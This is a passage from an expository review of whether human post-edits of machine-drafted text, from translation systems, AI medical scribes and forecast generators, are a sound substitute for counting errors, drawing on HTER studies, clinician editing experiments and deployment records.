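Typographical errors were the quickest to fix but accounted for the second-largest share of changed words in this table. Some students added a missing quotation mark by deleting the word before it and retyping both. Correcting names changed fewer words but took twice as long, presumably because the students had to look them up or think about them.

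Across all the edits, time and the share of words changed had a correlation of 0.10, far below the results from Scarton and colleagues. But the experiment was bound to produce a low figure. Every sentence had one error, so the amount of editing varied much less than in ordinary drafts, and the students did not have to search for errors. The calculation also seems to have included 78 edits of over 100 seconds, which Zaretskaya and colleagues elsewhere removed as probable distractions. The study supports the claim that different errors need different kinds of work better than it supports the claim that edit counts and time are unrelated.

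### Effort and quality

Even a perfect measure of editing time would not show how good a draft was. Denkowski and Lavie give two translations from Czech about the few applicants, out of many, who will fly to the United States. Human judges preferred the clumsier one, which ended "from many candidates, it's going to go to the US" and had an HTER of 0.40. The other, "Only crème de la crème of many customers will travel to the US", had an HTER of 0.20. It is easier to repair, but unedited it misinforms the reader about who is travelling. Denkowski and Lavie chose such examples to make their point and did the editing themselves, so the examples show that HTER and human judges can rank translations differently, but not how often they do.

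People can also prefer the output that appears to need more work. Vadehra and colleagues compared their predicted editing times with existing human rankings of grammar programs. In two rankings of six programs each, the programs people preferred tended to have shorter predicted times, with Spearman correlations of −0.96 and −0.71. In a ranking of 12 programs, the preferred programs tended to have longer predicted times, with a correlation of 0.48. They calculated these times from independent corrections, though, and using edited versions of each program's own output might have given a different result.

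In the clinical study, omissions affected both editing time and edit distance more than false statements did. The correlation with editing time was 0.78 for omissions and 0.60 for false statements. A software company that wanted to reduce doctors' editing time would therefore have good reason to work on omissions first, even if a wrong dose that takes two seconds to correct is more dangerous to a patient.

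## Studies in which several people edit the same text

An edit score depends on the editor as well as the draft. Another competent editor might make more or fewer changes to the same text, and the only way to find out is to have several people edit it. In the first HTER experiment, the editors' average scores differed, but some of the drafts they edited also differed, so the editors may not account for all of the difference in scores.

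### NIST's two trials

Before GALE adopted edit-based scoring, Przybocki and colleagues ran two trials. For the first, they took ten Arabic news articles and the English translations from a strong, a middling and a weak system. Five volunteers, four of them NIST scientists and one a high-school English teacher, each edited all thirty translations to match the meaning of a single reference. These are the resulting edits per 100 reference words:

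| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Editor 3 | Editor 4 | Editor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 27.9 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| System 2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 38.3 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| System 3 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 44.7 |

In a study by Przybocki and colleagues, every editor ranked the three systems in the same order. The editors agreed closely on how many edits the best system needed, but their scores for the worst one differed by up to 9 points. Przybocki and colleagues explain that a noisier draft leaves more room for clever editing.

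This is compatible with the Czech study, in which annotators' scores correlated least for the best translation, because the two studies measured different things. Editors have little to change in good drafts, so their totals are close. There is also little real variation between the sentences of a good draft, which lowers the correlation.

If NIST had saved money by giving each system to only one editor, with System 2 going to Editor 1 and System 3 to Editor 3, System 2 would have scored 45.1 and System 3 41.4. System 3 would have won by almost 4 points, although both editors considered it the worse system. Of the 20 ways to give these two systems to two different editors, 6 reverse their order. System 1 would have stayed first under any assignment, because its highest score is 10 points below the lowest score of any other system.

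The solution in this case is to have Editors 1 and 3 each edit half of the articles from both systems. If the halves are equally hard, System 2 scores about 41.7 and System 3 about 46.0. The amount of editing is the same, but the strict editor now raises both scores equally.

The second trial used 25 Chinese articles, each translated by two of the best systems of 2005. Some volunteers had found the first trial tiring, so each now edited only ten translations, and at least two people edited each translation. Przybocki and colleagues also judged how much of the original meaning every sentence conveyed. The edit scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with these judgements, compared with 0.79 for METEOR and 0.76 for BLEU. The 0.83 is higher than most correlations for single sentences, probably because errors average out over a whole article. It is also imprecise, since each editor's figure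 comes from ten articles, which would give a correlation of 0.83 a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.96.

### Rules for editing alike

Przybocki and colleagues wrote their editing rules to make editors agree, and revised them after each trial. Under the first version, editors had to keep any acceptable wording from the draft or the reference unless they thought of a much shorter replacement. The second version dropped this exception. For GALE itself, they planned to put less emphasis on fluency and much more on keeping the number of edits low.

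Editors will never agree on the best wording, but the minimum number of edits needed to make a text correct is fixed, even if nobody knows it. If all editors came close to that minimum, their scores would be similar.

Finding the minimum number of edits takes skill. NIST's *Post Editing Guidelines For BOLT Machine Translation Evaluation* (2014), written for a later US research programme, give an example about a speaker condemning several crimes. The machine translation had lost the word "annexation" and ended with "the Jordan Valley to impose facts on the ground, by force". One editor changed this to "the annexation of the Jordan Valley by imposing facts", which took five edits and gave an HTER of 13.2 percent. Another wrote "the Jordan Valley annexation to impose facts" and also restored a missing mention of assassinations, which the first had not done. This version took only two edits,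 for an HTER of 5.7 percent.

Strict rules of this kind also leave texts unfit to publish. NIST told editors not to change "A dog have I", because readers can understand it, but a translator working for a client would have to correct it. Minimal editing therefore makes scores more reliable but loses the main saving in work, which comes from using corrections that people make anyway.

### How far professionals differ

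Professional translators differ too. The International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation, or IWSLT, ran a yearly competition in which translators corrected machine translations of TED talks. Cettolo, Niehues and colleagues (2015), in *The IWSLT 2015 Evaluation Campaign*, gave each of five translators an equal, randomly chosen share of the drafts from five English-to-German systems. They checked that the shares were equally hard by also comparing the drafts with an independent reference:

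| Translator | HTER | TER of the same drafts, independent reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 42.7 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 55.8 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 56.4 |

Translator 2 made nearly twice as many edits as Translator 5 on drafts of the same quality. The 20-point gap between them is larger than the 15-point gap between the best and worst systems in the competition. The translators were closer together from Vietnamese to English, ranging from 37.1 to 46.4.

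In *DivEMT* (2022), translators varied widely in how many machine-translated sentences they accepted unchanged. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) reports that translators who worked on the same 100 sentences agreed poorly on the number of edits, but better on editing time. However, they could choose which suggested translation to start from, so some were not editing the same draft.

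An editor's background, as well as temperament, affects how much they change. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit French machine translations of scientific abstracts on language technology. One group were researchers in that field, and the other were mainly translators and linguists. Both were told to make the text acceptable for a French-language journal. The 24 drafts that both groups edited averaged 175 words before editing, 177 after the translators' edits and 196 after the researchers' edits. The roughly 20 words the researchers added are enough to put their average HTER at about 10 percent before counting any replaced words. The researchers were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, so some of them may have been improving the abstract instead of correcting the translation.

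### The closest of nine edited versions

The most informative data come from the IWSLT 2017 competition. *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, by Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, analyses them in detail. Nine neural systems translated the same 603 sentences from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian, and nine professional translators corrected the drafts against the original text. Each translator edited every sentence once and received an equal number of drafts from each system. Every sentence therefore has nine edited versions, each by a different translator. It also has an independent reference translation.

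Bentivogli and colleagues compared each draft with its own edited version, edited versions of other systems' drafts, and an independent reference. The reference was never the closest. The draft's own edited version was the closest for only about a third of the sentences, even though the editor had started from that draft. For another third it tied with at least one other version, and for the remaining third another system's edited version was closer.

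Averaged over the nine systems, the edits per 100 words were:

| Compared with | Dutch to German | Romanian to Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reference | 66.10 | 61.56 |
| The draft's own edited version | 29.96 | 31.25 |
| The closest of the nine edited versions | 23.80 | 23.64 |

Scoring a draft against its own edited version instead of an independent reference removes most of the penalty for harmless differences in wording, about 36 points for German. Letting the program choose among nine edited versions removes another 6 points. If all nine versions are correct, about a fifth of the edits counted in the German single-version score were unnecessary, and about a quarter in the Italian one. This share depends on the editor and would presumably be much larger with someone like Translator 2 from the 2015 competition.

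However, the closest version is sometimes the wrong standard. It can be close to the draft because its editor overlooked an error that both systems had made. The more versions there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them still contains the error. A score of 23.80 could therefore be too low for some drafts, and 29.96 is too high for many.

Human ratings help determine which problem is bigger. Bilingual linguists had rated the drafts by direct assessment, once against the original sentence and once against the independent reference. The figures below are sentence-level correlations, averaged over the nine systems, with the signs reversed so that higher is better.

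| Ratings | Closest of nine | Own edited version | Independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to German, raters saw the original | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.192 |
| Dutch to German, raters saw the reference | 0.449 | 0.410 | 0.358 |
| Romanian to Italian, raters saw the original | 0.529 | 0.431 | 0.214 |
| Romanian to Italian, raters saw the reference | 0.452 | 0.388 | 0.357 |

Choosing the closest of nine improved the correlation in every row, so it seems to remove more noise than it adds. If noise from individual editors were the only difference between the first two columns, it would make up at least 23 percent of the variation in the single-version scores for German, and about a third for Italian. (This follows from squaring the ratio of the two correlations in the rows where raters saw the original.)

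The values in the third column nearly double when raters see the reference, because the score is then based on the same text the raters see. Bentivogli and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the nine-language test by Graham and colleagues, where the editors had probably worked from the same references as the raters. This might have made HTER look better in that test than it was.

All of these correlations are modest, partly because they compare sentences from one system at a time and each sentence had few ratings. Adding editors also doesn't make an edit count reflect how serious each error is. For example, one Romanian sentence described an aircraft with no flaps, hinges or ailerons, but the Italian draft said it had no flowers, balconies or lists. The draft needed only 14 edits per 100 words to match the closest of nine versions, but raters gave it 28 out of 100.

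### Ranking systems with one version each

One edited version per draft was enough to rank whole systems, provided that the editors rotated. *Overview of the IWSLT 2017 Evaluation Campaign* (Cettolo, Federico and colleagues, 2017) lists the scores for each system. From Romanian to Italian, scoring against a single edited version put the nine systems in exactly the same order as scoring against the closest of nine versions. From Dutch to German, only the top three systems changed places. These were variants of Kyoto University's system, and their closest-of-nine scores were almost equal, at 20.31, 20.33 and 20.38.

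The independent reference also did surprisingly well here. Across the nine systems, the Spearman correlation between its scores and the ratings by people who saw the original is 0.87 for German and 0.73 for Italian. Scoring against the closest of nine edited versions gives 0.83 for both. Nine systems are too few to tell whether these differences are real, but a developer who only wants to know which system is best may gain little by paying for edits. Edited versions matter more for judging a single sentence, where the independent reference was poor, or for estimating how much correction a system's drafts need.

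### What the remedies cost

In a competition, comparing each draft with all nine edited versions requires no extra editing, because the translators have to correct the other eight systems' drafts anyway. A company with only one system would have to pay for eight more edited versions, though it could save money by reusing old ones. Bentivogli and colleagues found that six or seven edited versions of other systems' drafts gave the same average score as the edited version of the draft itself. A new system could then be scored without new editing, though comparing it with systems that had their own edited versions would be slightly unfair.

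*Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes the second round of GALE, in which two editors independently corrected every draft and two more people checked their work. The project needed 36 editors, whom the managers had tested and trained, and about 1,300 reviews of roughly 3 hours each. Evaluating three research teams therefore took about 3,900 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. This much labour weakens the case for using edited output to avoid the work of error annotation.

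Comparing several people's edits of the same text offers a way to tell corrections from matters of taste, which a single edit cannot do. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had three translators edit the same texts. They treated words that two of the three changed as minor errors, and words that all three changed as major ones. This filters out one person's preferences, but agreement is a doubtful measure of severity. All three translators will probably fix an obvious spelling mistake, but two of them may miss a wrong number.

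Rotation is the cheapest remedy, but someone has to decide who edits what. A hospital can't give a draft note to a randomly chosen physician, because only the one who saw the patient knows what happened. Physicians also differ in how much they edit, but the hospital could have each physician use two products in turn and compare the scores within each physician's notes. The five NIST editors differed by up to 9 points on how much work a system needed, but they all ranked the systems in the same order.

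## Experiments on what editors miss and what they keep

Averaging over several editors evens out differences of taste, but it cannot reveal an error that most of them overlook. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often editors overlook errors in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them.

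Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

When 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, 13 to 15 of them missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts and that only one physician addressed all four.

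These figures imply that 7 to 9 physicians sent each faulty draft without editing it, and another 4 to 8 edited it but left the error in.

### How a missed error becomes a good score

Only five physicians caught the mistake about the child. Suppose that draft had 100 words and correcting it meant replacing 20 of them. Suppose also that 8 of the other 15 physicians sent it unedited and 7 replaced five words elsewhere:

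| What the physician does | Physicians | Words replaced | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft unedited | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Changes some wording but leaves the error | 7 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Corrects the error | 5 | 20 | 0.80 |

The dangerous draft has an average similarity of 0.93. A harmless draft in which every physician replaced ten words for stylistic reasons would score 0.90, so the dangerous draft would look better. In ordinary use only one physician answers each message, and the dangerous draft would have a 75 percent chance of scoring at least 0.95.

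A draft that a physician sends unedited gets a perfect score, but it may still contain an error. In the simulation, 4 of 18 drafts (22 percent) were faulty. If physicians sent 40 percent of the faulty drafts unedited and never edited a correct one, each would send an average of 1.6 faulty drafts and 14 correct ones unedited. In this best case, 10 percent of the drafts with a perfect score would contain an error. If physicians also left only 40 percent of the correct drafts unedited, that share would rise to 22 percent, the same as among all drafts, and a draft with a perfect score would be no more likely to be correct than any other.

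Missed errors matter less when the aim is to compare products. If doctors catch a third of the errors in every product's drafts, all the scores are too high but the order can still be right. But the share they catch probably varies. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Suppose two products each make 60 errors per 100 notes, but one writes more fluently, and doctors catch only a third of its errors compared with half of the other's. The more fluent product then gets 20 corrections instead of 30, so it looks a third better although it is no safer.

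Trust seems to matter too. In the simulation, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. The 2026 survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that clinicians reported checking an average of 70 percent of AI-drafted content, and that those with more trust checked less. The more trusting clinicians may have been complacent, or may have sensibly concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong.

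Four errors are too few to establish a general miss rate, and a physician might read a reply to a real patient more carefully. The four do cover different kinds of mistake. Physicians in the simulation missed the misspelt drug name and the outdated vaccine advice about as often as the two overlooked emergencies, although the review *For the record* suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

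### Staying close to the draft

Even an editor who catches every error will usually produce something closer to the draft than they would have written unaided, because changing a sentence takes more effort than keeping it. Suppose a doctor writing unaided would have used 60 of the words in a 100-word draft. Of the other 40, 10 are wrong and 30 are acceptable. A careful editor replaces the 10 wrong words and keeps 90, while a careless one keeps all 100 and would do the same if 20 were wrong.

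This pull towards a starting point is called anchoring. It leads editors to keep errors as well as harmless wording, and keeping either raises the similarity score.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write notes for the same 50 cases twice. The physicians first wrote each note themselves. After an hour's break, they edited a language model's draft for each case, in random order. The edited notes had an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.83 to the drafts and 0.69 to the notes the same physicians had written themselves.

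One of the six physicians differed from the rest, with edited notes that scored 0.54 against the drafts and 0.59 against the manual notes, a gap small enough to be chance. The overall average against the drafts was 0.83, so the other five must have averaged about 0.89. Because all six edited the same 50 drafts, the drafts would look excellent or mediocre depending on who edited them. An audit found only six omissions and one invented statement in the drafts, so most of the changes by the physician who differed were probably not corrections.

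The gap between 0.83 and 0.69 is what anchoring would produce, but there are other explanations:

- The drafts were good. Raters who didn't know which notes were which gave them 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for the manual notes, so physicians had good reason to keep the text.
- Song and colleagues had trained the model on cases from the same hospital, which probably left fewer matters of local style to change.
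- A program added standard advice for patients to every draft. Physicians who left it in raised the similarity to the draft without making any judgement about the model's writing.
- People rarely write the same note twice in the same words. Two manual notes by one physician might also have a similarity of about 0.69, and having the physicians write a second set without drafts would have settled this.

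*Augmentation or erosion?* describes stronger evidence that suggestions change expert judgement, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The radiologists had no text to rewrite, so reluctance to type can't explain the effect.

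Edited replies to patients also stay close to their AI drafts. In the hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of it. This figure excludes the drafts they rejected almost entirely.

### Edits that did not improve the draft

The substitution also assumes that editors leave good text alone. In the discharge study, raters scored the edited notes slightly lower than the raw drafts for correctness (4.38 against 4.45) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34), but higher for conciseness. However, the raters had seen each draft six times, and when Song and colleagues counted only the ratings from the first viewing, conciseness was the only clear difference. Physicians had mostly shortened the notes, and an edit count would treat those changes as evidence of errors.

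Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. The system drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. Experienced primary care physicians, who could read the full transcript, then edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. They did the same with drafts from human clinicians, without knowing who had written which.

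Across all these drafts, the overseeing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the sections. They consistently corrected invented statements. But other physicians who rated the system's drafts before and after editing found no significant improvement in quality of care measures, including the appropriateness of the diagnoses and treatment plans. Going by the published percentages, editing improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. When early-career physicians had written the drafts, editing improved the diagnoses in 12 cases.

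A similarity score would count the harmful changes in those 13 cases against the draft. It would also penalize the system for explaining why it favoured a diagnosis, because the overseeing physicians often deleted those explanations to shorten the note.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations that are less critical of the editors. The system's diagnoses were better to begin with, which left less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. The editors had no special training, and they may have had different readers in mind from the raters, such as patients or billing staff. The rating scales may also have missed the value of removing an invented detail or adding a safety warning. These explanations are reasonable, but if experienced physicians disagree about whether a change was an improvement, the number of changes is still a poor measure of how many errors the draft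 had.

In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' *Editing with AI* (2025), nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited a language model's draft for others, and for the rest told the model what to change. Three different doctors answered each question, each using a different method.

When the doctors edited directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Similarity scoring therefore gave the draft full credit for advice that its editor disagreed with. Surgeons differ on this, so it's debatable whether the advice was an error, but an annotator could have recorded the doubt.

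When the doctors gave instructions instead of typing, they changed 51 of the 144 drafts. Since an unchanged draft gets a perfect score, the share of perfect scores would fall from 76 percent with typing to 65 percent with instructions. Different doctors handled each question, which may account for some of the gap.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the changes from both methods into types:

| Type of change | Number |
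|---|---|
| Correcting something wrong or ambiguous | 27 |
| Deleting unnecessary detail | 63 |
| Adding missing or local information | 43 |
| Rewording | 9 |

Fewer than one change in five corrected a wrong or ambiguous statement. In one serious case, the draft assured patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do. Some additions repaired real omissions, but the most common change was deleting unnecessary detail. Other ophthalmologists rated the edited answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch, but a good edited answer is weak evidence that the draft was good.

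### Error counts before and after editing

The most direct test is to annotate the errors in a text, have someone edit it, and annotate it again. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) did this with MQM in *Beyond Human-Only*, using translations by a professional, one of the best machine translation systems of 2023, and a middling system. Lower MQM scores mean fewer or milder errors. The last column gives the BLEU similarity between each translation and its edited version, out of 100.

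| Translation | MQM before editing | MQM after editing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, professional | 3.79 | 3.53 | 95 |
| English to German, best system | 3.30 | 2.98 | 81 |
| English to German, middling system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 70 |
| Chinese to English, professional | 2.05 | 1.91 | 88 |
| Chinese to English, best system | 2.22 | 1.87 | 84 |
| Chinese to English, middling system | 3.98 | 2.23 | 68 |

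Editing removed over 40 percent of the error points from the middling systems' translations. It removed 10 percent from the best systems' translations for German and 16 percent for English. The edited version of the best German translation, which a similarity score would treat as correct, still had 2.98 points, down from 3.30. Some of these points may reflect the annotators' taste, but many probably mark errors that the editors left in or introduced.

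Similarity ranks the two machine systems correctly for both languages but makes them look closer in quality than they were. Editors removed eight times as many error points from the middling German translation as from the best one (2.62 against 0.32), but their edits lowered similarity by only about one and a half times as much (30 BLEU points against 19). This comparison is rough because BLEU points are not proportional to the number of edits, but it suggests that much of the editing of the best translation had little to do with errors an annotator would mark.

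Similarity to the edited output ranked the professional's German translation above the best system's, even though annotators found more errors in the professional's. Editors changed only 35 percent of the professional's segments, compared with 68 percent of the system's. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the wording seems familiar. Similarity ranked all three Chinese-to-English translations correctly, but misrankings could become more common as machine drafts read more like human writing.

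An older experiment compared the errors before and after editing for each passage of the original. In Daems, Macken and Vandepitte's *On the origin of errors*, translation students edited machine translations of four English news articles into Dutch, with no time limit. Of 103 passages with errors in the machine translation, 61 still had errors in at least one student's version. Another 46 passages had no errors until a student introduced them while editing.

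Those counts overstate how often individual students erred, because three to eight students edited each article and a passage counted if any one of them made a mistake. Editing greatly reduced the errors, by up to 83 percent for problems with the Dutch itself. The students were good at fixing word order and subject-verb agreement, but they more often left words with the wrong sense or words that don't normally go together. An edit count would therefore have given too much weight to grammar and too little to meaning.

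### When editors catch most errors

Dictated medical notes give a much better result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from the software's draft through editing by a professional transcriptionist to the physician's signature:

| Version of the notes | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
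|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 8,161 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 |

Transcriptionists removed 94 percent of the errors and 91 percent of the significant ones. The physicians then removed about half of the remaining significant errors, so a second check by someone with different knowledge clearly helped in this case. Liu and colleagues had professional translations edited twice. The second round lowered the MQM score from 1.91 to 1.82 for English but raised it from 3.53 to 3.70 for German.

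For dictated notes, counting edits is nearly the same as counting errors, because the correct text is what the physician said and Zhou and colleagues counted inserted, deleted and substituted words as errors. A similarity score would therefore be a good substitute for annotation, except where editors changed style or content. But editors still missed serious errors. In one note, the physician prescribed oxycodone "PRN", meaning only as needed. The software dropped the term and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the note prescribed an opioid every four hours regardless of pain.

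Dictation also shows why access to the source matters, since an editor can check each word against what the physician said. The physicians overseeing Google's system had a transcript and corrected statements it had invented. But the physicians in the simulation could read the patients' messages, and most still missed the signs of an emergency. They had to think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention, which is harder than comparing two texts.

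Expertise helps people catch errors, but even experts miss many. In the discharge study, five of the six physicians removed the invented statement, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The physician who left it in was the least experienced. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

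The evidence on time pressure is the weakest, because none of these experiments compared editors with and without a deadline. The Dutch students had unlimited time and still left errors in. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relation between how fast professional translators worked and how much they improved a text. These results are mild evidence that haste is not the only reason editors miss errors, though translators who choose to work fast are in a different position from doctors who have to because patients are waiting.

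Highlighting suspect words for editors may help more. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in machine translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators who saw suspect words highlighted corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than those who didn't. But most of the translators thought the highlights had not helped them find errors.

The highlights also changed how much the translators edited overall. Translators into Italian changed 5 percent of the characters without highlights and 12 to 16 percent with them. Translators into Dutch changed 14 percent without highlights and 9 to 11 percent with them. Adding highlighting to a company's editing software could therefore sharply raise or lower its similarity scores even if the drafts stayed the same.

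A hospital could also use planted errors to estimate how many mistakes its similarity scores miss. It could give its doctors practice cases with known mistakes and record how many of each kind they correct. If they caught nine in ten wrong doses but only one in three missed diagnoses, the hospital could rely somewhat on the edits to count dosing errors, but would need someone to annotate a sample of notes to count missed diagnoses.

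## Records from systems in use

Organisations whose staff correct drafts as part of their normal work often have both versions of every text to compare, but the records seldom show why someone made a change.

### Weather forecasts for oil rigs

In 2003 a program called SumTime-Mousam drafted about 150 marine forecasts a day for Weathernews, a company that supplied forecasts to offshore oil rigs. Professional forecasters corrected the drafts before sending them to clients. The program's developers compared 2,728 drafts with the corrected versions, about a million words in total, and expected that forecasters had changed only mistakes.

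Forecasters also made edits for other reasons. Three forecasters usually replaced "easing" with "decreasing". A single decision could also produce three edits, because a forecaster who cut the middle part of a three-part wind forecast also had to delete "then" from the last part and put back the wind direction. Individual forecasters edited between 4 and 93 percent of the phrases, and the one who edited 93 percent was among the most experienced.

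The developers still found the records useful for estimating effort. They counted an addition or a replacement as five times the effort of a deletion, and on that basis correcting the drafts took about 15 percent of the effort of writing the forecasts by hand. The records also showed that forecasters mostly deleted words, so the program was too wordy. But the developers concluded that finding specific faults would have required asking the forecasters about their edits.

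Some of the rewording may have made the forecasts worse. In a preliminary test, readers made fewer comprehension mistakes when a person chose the content and the program chose the words.

### The pilot at Davis

In the two-month pilot at Davis in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe, which drafts a note from a recording of the consultation. They produced 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 individual notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. The physicians found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent of the drafts they rated.

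The average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. The physicians had different patients, but they all used the same software, so it is hard to believe that one physician's drafts were 36 times as bad as another's.

The overall figures also suggest that physicians edited many drafts in which they saw no error. They reported an error of more than negligible severity in 32 percent of the drafts they rated but edited 85 percent of the notes with editing data. If both samples are typical of the whole pilot, at least 53 percent of the notes had edits but no such error. That is more than 60 percent of the edited notes. Physicians may have left some errors out of the survey, which took them well under a minute, but they would have had to leave out a great many to explain the difference.

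The specialties show the same mismatch. Taylor and colleagues scored the quality of each draft out of 4, with one point allotted to each of four kinds of problem (omissions, invented statements, wrongly included information and bias) and deductions based on severity.

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median score (range) | Notes with editing data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
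| Family practice | 182 | 4.00 (1.80 to 4.00) | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.00 (1.40 to 4.00) | 364 | 9.5% |
| Paediatrics | 18 | 3.80 (3.00 to 4.00) | 4 | 22.4% |
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.00 (4.00 to 4.00) | 21 | 34.4% |

The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of their drafts a perfect score but edited them more heavily than any other specialty in the table. Their least edited note had 8.9 percent of its words changed. A hospital judging the software by edit rate would have concluded that it worked worst in the only specialty where physicians reported no problems.

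The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. If these drafts had contained errors at the overall rate of 32 percent, the chance that all 26 would be clean is about 1 in 20,000. But only three otolaryngologists took part, and they may have rated leniently. The survey asked whether the draft omitted anything the physician would have included, so a physician who added several sentences should probably have reported an omission. The mismatch could therefore come from a fault in the ratings as well as in the edit rate.

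Comparing edits and ratings for the same notes would help, but Taylor and colleagues did not match them, and the pilot was too small for the comparison to show much. If the notes with editing data were a random selection, they would include about 45 of the 356 rated drafts, and only two or three of those would contain a serious error. Taylor and colleagues say their health system is now looking into how the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

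### What the edits are about

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues sorted edits by subject. They sampled 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine, by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each consisting of the shortest run of whole sentences that contained the change. Eight doctoral students then labelled every edit with as many of 11 codes as applied:

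| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or clinical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

At most 19 percent of the edits had a code for wording or style. This seems to support using similarity scores, because if most edits concern clinical facts, an edit count might be a fair measure of factual errors.

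However, the codes record what an edit was about, not whether the draft was wrong. One clinician changed "Lexapro" to "escitalopram", the generic name of the same drug, and this edit fits the medication code just as a corrected dose would. The codebook's example of an edit to a test is deleting "EEG not done", a statement that may have been true. The codebook had no code for shortening or rearranging text, although Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often did both. When Sharma and colleagues sorted ophthalmologists' edits by purpose, fewer than one in five corrected something wrong or ambiguous.

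Some edits also add information that was not available to the software. A hand surgeon added measurements for individual fingers, which a surgeon may never say aloud during an examination. In another note, the clinician changed the draft's diagnosis from dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, to a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test. If the result arrived after the visit, the draft had correctly recorded what the clinician thought at the time.

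The students' agreement was moderate, averaging 0.568 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. Guo and colleagues did not check the drafts or the edits against recordings, so they could not tell how many edits were corrections or how many errors remained.

Such records also cannot easily show which product is better. The notes came from two vendors' software, and 32 percent of the edits to Vendor A's drafts involved medication, compared with 22 percent for Vendor B. But 76 of Vendor A's 109 notes were from family medicine, internal medicine or rheumatology, while Vendor B had all 15 notes from geriatric medicine and 14 of the 15 from orthopaedic surgery. The two sets of notes therefore differed in their doctors and patients as well as their software, and Guo and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare vendors.

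Clinicians' reasons for editing are similarly mixed. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those whose notes involved more complex reasoning and faced more scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers put more effort into editing. They corrected errors and restored missing details, but also rewrote text to fit the norms of their specialty. Some used the software only for the sections they considered reliable.

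### Sections that clinicians leave out

If clinicians use only the better sections, the edit rate will make the software look better than it is. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, started with 98,331 drafted sections from Irvine and excluded 32,034 because the final text was empty. Some of these may be gaps in the data, but many are probably unused drafts, because clinicians at Irvine choose which drafted sections to put in a note.

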